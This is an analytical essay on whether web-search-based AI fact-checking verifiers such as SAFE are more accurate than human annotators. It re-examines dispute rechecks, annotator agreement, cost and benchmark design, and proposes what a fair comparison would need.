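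| Set | Disputes | Models right | Label right | Models' lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 21 | +8.1 points |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 | 15 | −1.3 points |
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 36 | −5.6 points |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 26 | −10.0 points |

Overall, the models were right in 84 of the 182 disputes, or 46%. They were more accurate than their scores against the original labels suggested, but still slightly less accurate than the labels themselves. BEGIN was the only dataset where the models were clearly more accurate than the labels.

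The corrections also changed the ranking of individual models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on examples from the same four sets, fell from second to eighth. Part of this change was inevitable because the researchers corrected a label only when it contradicted the combined verdict, which GPT-4 had helped to produce. DeBERTa-v3 may also have learned the original annotators' mistakes during training.

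Huang and colleagues rechecked disagreements in the same way when they tested DeepFact-Eval on three older benchmarks. On SciFact, the set of biomedical claims, it matched the label on 159 of 188 claims, or 84.6%. The researchers examined the other 29:

- In 12 cases, the evidence supplied with the claim didn't justify the label. One label accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the cited study had found no convincing link only for common variants of the gene.
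- In 7 cases, the experts weren't confident enough to decide.
- In the other 10, the experts preferred DeepFact-Eval's explanation 4 times and the benchmark's 6 times.

Huang and colleagues counted DeepFact-Eval as right in the first 12 cases and assumed it was also right in 40% of the undecided ones, which gave an estimated accuracy of 94.7%. A bad label doesn't prove that the verifier was right, but leaving those 12 claims out gives nearly the same figure, 94%. The estimate depends much more on the 159 agreed claims, which nobody rechecked.

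Some labels are also disputed because the evidence changed after the annotators wrote them. A SciFact claim that ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events matched a large study from 2011. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because later research with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Either verdict could be defended, depending on the date the claim refers to.

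The results on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to expert-written questions, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Specialists rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing the label or the verifier's verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. However, the specialists were allowed to use language models, which could make the same mistakes as the verifier.

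The verifier disagreed with the human labels on 36 of 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers. The researchers judged that 32 of the 36 disagreements probably came from problems with the labels. For example, one label rejected the claim that an abacus doesn't need much energy. They give the verifier's corrected accuracy as 93.0%, which counts it as right on only 22 of the disputed claims. Counting it as right on all 32 would give 98%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

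### Checking the agreed cases as well

A random sample of agreed claims is enough to estimate *a*, the error rate among them. If people recheck 100 claims and find five mistakes, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. That is fairly wide, but much better than assuming the rate is zero. The recheckers need better evidence than the original annotators had, or they will miss the same facts.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two model judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, comes closer to this method. Reviewers who couldn't see the existing labels re-examined every item in a subset of 990 on which at least one judge contradicted the label, as well as a sample on which both judges matched it. Where the two judges disagreed, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 more often than the labels had, which increased its lead by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another.

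Experts who recheck human labels can also be wrong. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed earlier annotators' decisions about errors in medical text. When two reviewers saw the same passage, their agreement was low. The paper recommends treating their decisions as further evidence instead of the final truth. If reviewers disagree that often, *w* and *v* are uncertain too, and a small lead in the disputes may depend on who did the rechecking.

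## Do search-using verifiers beat human annotators?

The best-known evidence that search-using verifiers beat human annotators comes from SAFE, Google DeepMind's verifier. Wei and colleagues ran it on about 16,000 claims from the biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. VentureBeat reports that SAFE's verdicts matched the human labels on 72% of the claims, and that SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. It also cost about 20 times less than the annotators. Wei and colleagues concluded that language model agents "can achieve superhuman rating performance".

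### What 76 wins in 100 disputes can establish

SAFE and the annotators disagreed on 28% of the claims. In the sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. The annotators were right in at most 24, since both sides can be wrong when there are more than two labels. If the sample is typical, only SAFE was right on about 21.3% of all claims (0.28 × 0.76) and only the annotators were right on at most about 6.7% (0.28 × 0.24), so SAFE's accuracy was at least 14.6 percentage points higher.

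How accurate SAFE is also depends on the agreed verdicts, which a sample of disagreements leaves out.

| Agreed verdicts that are right | SAFE's accuracy | Annotators' accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 79% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 80% | 79% | 64% |

SAFE is right more than nine times in ten only in the first row, which requires that SAFE and the annotators never made the same mistake.

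A sample of 100 disputes is large enough to show whether SAFE or the annotators were right more often. The 95% interval for the share in which SAFE was right runs from 66% to 84%, which gives it a lead of 9 to 19 points if the annotators were right in all the others. For the lead to disappear, at least 26 of the recheck's 76 rulings for SAFE would have to be mistakes. That would be a lot, but rechecking is difficult. The two researchers who re-examined suspicious labels for Seo and colleagues initially agreed on only about half of them. A rechecker who sees a verifier's search results and reasoning next to a bare human label may also favour the verifier.

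### The annotators' own agreement points to a higher accuracy

According to the table, the annotators were right on 79% of the claims at most. Min and colleagues had two people label some of the biographies independently, and these pairs agreed on 91% of the claims. Suppose there are only two possible labels, each annotator is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

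*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.91

This gives *p* = 0.95. Calculated separately for each system, the annotators' accuracy would be about 98% on InstructGPT's claims, 95% on ChatGPT's and 94% on PerplexityAI's. Allowing for a third label hardly changes the result.

Two annotators who were each right 79% of the time would agree on about 67% of claims. The observed agreement of 91% is somewhat uncertain because it comes from biographies of about 18 people, but the 24-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

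Errors among the agreed verdicts can't explain the conflict either, because they would only lower the annotators' accuracy further. To be right on 95% of all claims, the annotators would have had to be right in at least 83% of their disagreements with SAFE, but they were right in at most 24%.

### Where SAFE's wins could have come from

The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but two people can miss the same fact, especially when it is on another page. Even so, shared mistakes would have to be very common to explain the gap. Two annotators who agree on 91% of claims but are only 79% accurate would have to make the same mistake on about 17% of all claims.

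Min and colleagues' recheck of PerplexityAI claims marked as unsupported gives no sign of this. The wrong labels it found amounted to about 1% of all that system's claims. The recheck didn't cover claims marked as supported, so it could have missed mistakes there. But an annotator who marks a claim as supported should have found a passage that supports it, so it seems unlikely that both annotators would often make this mistake.

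SAFE also checked claims against the web, while the annotators used English Wikipedia. They would therefore disagree about a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia, like the one about Hibo Wardere's memoir, even if both followed their instructions perfectly. If the recheck was based on whether the claim was true, SAFE would be counted as correct.

This effect could account for roughly 3 to 7 of the 21 points that SAFE won. Based on the shares that Min and colleagues published, the annotators marked about 27% of all claims as not supported. In the check of 30 such claims about obscure people, 10% were true. If that share held for all the unsupported claims, true claims missing from Wikipedia would make up about 3% of all claims, or 7% at the top of the confidence interval.

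The label "irrelevant" could account for more of the disagreements. Min and colleagues' annotators gave it to about 14% of the claims, again calculated from the published shares. SAFE can also return this verdict, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which uses a modified version of SAFE and lists its verdicts as supported, irrelevant and unsupported. But SAFE and the annotators may often have disagreed about what counts as irrelevant.

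In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a model asked for a biography of John Estes wrote about William Estes, an American actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators marked every claim in the sentence as irrelevant, including the claim that William Estes is an actor, which a web search would easily confirm. If SAFE accepted that claim and the recheck tested only whether it was true, SAFE would be counted as right in a disagreement that had nothing to do with the annotator's ability to check facts.

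SAFE can also make the opposite mistake and discard relevant claims. In one example from Song and colleagues, the question was how castles looked at their peak. SAFE discarded as irrelevant the answer's claim that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built from 1232 to 1239. In their small test, SAFE wrongly discarded about 6% of all claims. If it did this as often on the biographies, these errors could explain most of the disputes it didn't win.

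If individual annotators are 95% accurate, their ordinary mistakes would add about 5 points. Gaps in Wikipedia (3 to 7 points) and irrelevant claims (up to 14 points) could bring the total to 22 to 26 points, enough to account for the 21 points that SAFE won. These estimates are generous because SAFE would not have been right in every such case. But they show that SAFE could have won most of its disputes against careful annotators simply because the annotators were following different instructions.

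### A test where people could search the web

Zhao and colleagues removed one of these differences by letting their annotators use the whole internet. They hired three university students, trained them for 40 minutes and had them practise on 50 examples. The students then labelled all 786 claims independently. They could accept a claim that reliable sources strongly implied but didn't state outright.

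SAFE agreed with the majority of the students on 84.5% of the claims, compared with 72% in the original test. This fits the idea that some of the original disputes arose because the annotators could use only Wikipedia. It doesn't prove it, because the claims were different and partly came from newer models, there were only two labels, and a majority of three people is more reliable than one person.

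The published counts also show that SAFE agreed with individual students less often than the students agreed with each other. All three students agreed on 685 claims and split two to one on the other 101, so any two students agreed 91.4% of the time on average. SAFE's average agreement with a single student was at most 88.8%, even if its verdicts on the split claims fell as favourably as possible. BAFE, the verifier that checks Wikipedia before Google, agreed with a single student between 85% and 92% of the time, so it might have matched the students' 91.4%.

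On these claims, SAFE agreed with the students less than they agreed with each other. It could still have been at least as accurate, because the students could have shared mistakes that SAFE avoided. Nobody reported rechecking the 122 claims on which SAFE differed from the majority. SAFE would have to be right on half of them to be as accurate as the majority. SAFE was wrong in both examples that Zhao and colleagues published, about *City of God* and Antonio Gasalla, but they chose those examples to show its weaknesses.

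The students' disagreements were mostly about interpretation. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of them and attributed 24% to annotation errors. One claim was that Pharaoh Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. Some students accepted it because Ramesses had defended the country against outside threats, while others thought defending a country was not the same as making it stable. On claims like this, calling either a person or a verifier more accurate means little.

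### Whether the annotators were underpaid crowd workers

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, objected to the word "superhuman". According to VentureBeat, he suggested that it might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE needed to be compared with expert fact-checkers, and called for more detail on the annotators' qualifications and pay.

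Min and colleagues had already published much of that detail. The annotators were Upwork freelancers whom the researchers had screened for fact-checking skills. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, similar to the $15 Zhao and colleagues paid students and the $18 Song and colleagues paid annotators. "Crowd worker" fairly describes how the researchers found them, but it wrongly suggests unscreened people doing odd jobs for very low pay. Marcus's main point still stands, though, because listing fact-checking as a skill is not the same as having worked as a fact-checker for a newspaper.

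A stronger objection is that the annotators probably had little time. At the hourly rates above, the 12 cents that Min and colleagues paid per claim covers 17 to 28 seconds of work. The annotators saved time by checking three biographies of the same person together, but they still had about 30 to 50 minutes for roughly 100 claims. Even professionals would miss facts on other pages at that speed.

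Expertise doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. In the DeepFact study by Huang and colleagues, an AI agent beat specialists working alone on the hidden test sentences. If the sentences were independent, a margin that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But the test contained many planted errors, which favoured a strict judge, and the specialists were researchers in the subject rather than professional fact-checkers. The agent was also a more thorough system than SAFE.

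### Whether biographies are a fair test

Song and colleagues object that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE against people only on biographies. Wei and colleagues then used SAFE to score 13 language models on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, without human labels to check its verdicts against.

LongFact is also less varied than its range of topics suggests. Song and colleagues found that six of the topics, including mathematics, medicine and philosophy, consist mostly of questions about who someone is. Others, such as sports, contain only simple questions about people and things. The answers are therefore full of short statements about names and dates, which a few search snippets can often confirm.

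This objection matters because verifiers that beat human annotators on biographies might not beat them on other text. An annotator can read several pages and judge whether they support a general statement about, say, medieval trade, but a verifier that reads only snippets will tend to reject the statement. SAFE's low score on the specialist reports in the DeepFact study fits this, although the sentence-level scoring also lowered it.

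### Cost, scale and consistency

Even if SAFE isn't better than a good fact-checker, it could still be worth using. Few researchers can pay professionals to check every answer from every new model, so they usually choose between an automatic verifier, freelancers working quickly, and no check at all. A verifier that does as well as the freelancers for much less money would let researchers test many more models, as Wei and colleagues did.

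The saving depends on the model and prices. One twentieth of Min and colleagues' $4 per biography would be 20 cents, but Zhao and colleagues spent 49 cents per biography running SAFE, about an eighth of the $4. Their biographies were somewhat longer, so the cost per claim was about a tenth of the human cost. Song and colleagues estimated that just using GPT-4 to rewrite the claims and check their relevance would cost at least 1.7 cents per claim. That is nearly three times 0.6 cents, which is what the whole process would cost at a twentieth of the human cost.

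In Zhao and colleagues' test, SAFE took about 39 seconds per claim, longer than Min and colleagues appear to have paid their annotators to spend on one. Its advantage is that a researcher can run thousands of checks at once without recruiting or training anyone.

A verifier also applies the same instructions to every claim and doesn't get tired, but its answers can vary. On identical requests, Pavlíček and colleagues' judging model gave the same answer 93% of the time in one test and every time in another. The 93% is barely above the rate at which two of Min and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other. Consistency can also be a disadvantage. If several annotators have different blind spots, some of their mistakes will cancel out or show up as disagreements, while a verifier that misreads a certain kind of snippet will misread it in every answer.

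These arguments justify using a verifier to compare models if someone measures its errors, but they don't show that the verifier is more accurate than people.

### OpenAI's case for its own grader

OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 for the model with web access that graded GPT-5's answers. This grader picked out factual claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and marked the ones it judged wrong. People independently judged the same claims and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

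The check has the same weakness as the one for SAFE, and it also misses errors in claims that the grader failed to pick out. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of claims or the share of disputes decided in the grader's favor, so readers can't calculate the size of its lead. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it used the grader to report how much its new models had improved.

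If the grader won 76% of its disputes, as SAFE did, its accuracy would be 94% at most. That sounds high, but the rates it was measuring are low. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
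| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

A grader that was wrong about 6% of claims would make more mistakes than the total number of errors it reported for gpt-5-thinking.

The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the chart. If the claims that people checked had the same mix as those in the chart, the grader would have marked at most 13% of them as wrong, which would explain at most 13 of the 25 points of disagreement. The other 12 points or more would be claims that people marked as wrong and the grader accepted. For the grader to have found more real errors than the people, many of those human verdicts must have been false alarms. Alternatively, the checked claims may have contained more errors than those in the chart, or people may have been able to give an answer such as "unsure". Each explanation would imply a different accuracy for the grader.

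Grading errors can make a new model's improvement look smaller or larger than it is. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's. If the grader caught 80% of real errors but wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims for both models, the true rates would be about 2% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.6% for o3, a fall of 85%. If it flagged no correct claims but caught 80% of o3's errors and only 40% of gpt-5-thinking's, the true fall would be 29%. This second case could arise if the new model's remaining mistakes were unusually hard to detect. Measuring the grader's agreement with humans separately for each model would help to tell the two cases apart.

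The 75% agreement doesn't apply to the o3-based check that produced the hallucination rates of about 1% or less in the same system card. OpenAI's description of that check includes no comparison with human verdicts.

OpenAI's later cards give less information about how well the grading works. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again uses a model with web access to find errors. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of difficult prompts, including one on medicine, law and finance. The section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the grader agrees with people. The 75% agreement from 2025 can't be used instead, because it was measured on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. The new grader could be much better, but the medical and legal claims may also be much harder to check.

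The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) neither describes nor validates the grader. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes them as finding "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a difference between two models could be due to chance.

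The Astra card adds a useful measure. OpenAI uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and reports whether the new model repeats that error. Looking for one known mistake should be easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones. But users can be wrong too, and the measure can't detect new mistakes.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would require people and verifiers to answer the same question, with the same labels and for the same date. The test by Niwa and colleagues shows how to arrange this using reference dates and shared web pages. The annotators had 9.4 pages per claim on average, and only two of the 1,913 claims had no page from an approved site. The test didn't compare people with verifiers, but other researchers could do so by asking a new group of people to judge the same claims.

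Given only the quoted passage, two further annotators in that test each matched 94% of the labels they checked, while the best of the six models had a macro-F1 of 0.77. Accuracy and macro-F1 aren't directly comparable, and the annotators may have known the labelling rules better, but the gap is large enough to hint that people read evidence better than these models do. A verifier might still make up for weaker reading by searching more widely, so a full comparison would need one test where people and verifiers get identical pages and another where both search for themselves.

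The result will also depend on which people take part and how long they have. Researchers could test both freelancers and professional fact-checkers, giving some 30 seconds per claim and others ten minutes. They should score each person's verdicts as well as the majority vote, since a verifier might beat most individuals but lose to three people voting together. They should also report the verifier's time and cost per claim.

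A comparison of verifiers with human annotators needs correct answers that come from neither. Hidden claims with known answers, like those in the DeepFact study, reveal mistakes that people and verifiers share. But natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so reviewers should also recheck ordinary claims. These reviewers should come from outside the company that built the verifier and should not know which verdict came from a person. They should see the evidence from both in the same format.

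These reviewers would need to check a random sample of agreed verdicts along with the disputes. For SAFE, rechecking 100 agreed verdicts as well as the 100 disputes would have been a small addition. If reviewers had found about 5% of the agreed verdicts wrong, they could have estimated SAFE's accuracy to within about four points.

The claims should come from several kinds of text, with false support and false rejection reported separately for each. Otherwise a verifier could outscore human annotators by accepting nearly every claim in biographies, or by rejecting nearly every claim in a set full of planted errors.

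Such a test would not need to be very large. If a person and a verifier differed in accuracy by five points and exactly one of them was right on 20% of the claims, about 620 independent claims would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for their labels, the reference labels would cost about $4,700. If the difference were only two points and exactly one was right on 10% of the claims, the test would need about 2,000 claims and $15,000 of labels. Paying the people being tested would cost extra, and more claims would be needed if many came from the same answer.
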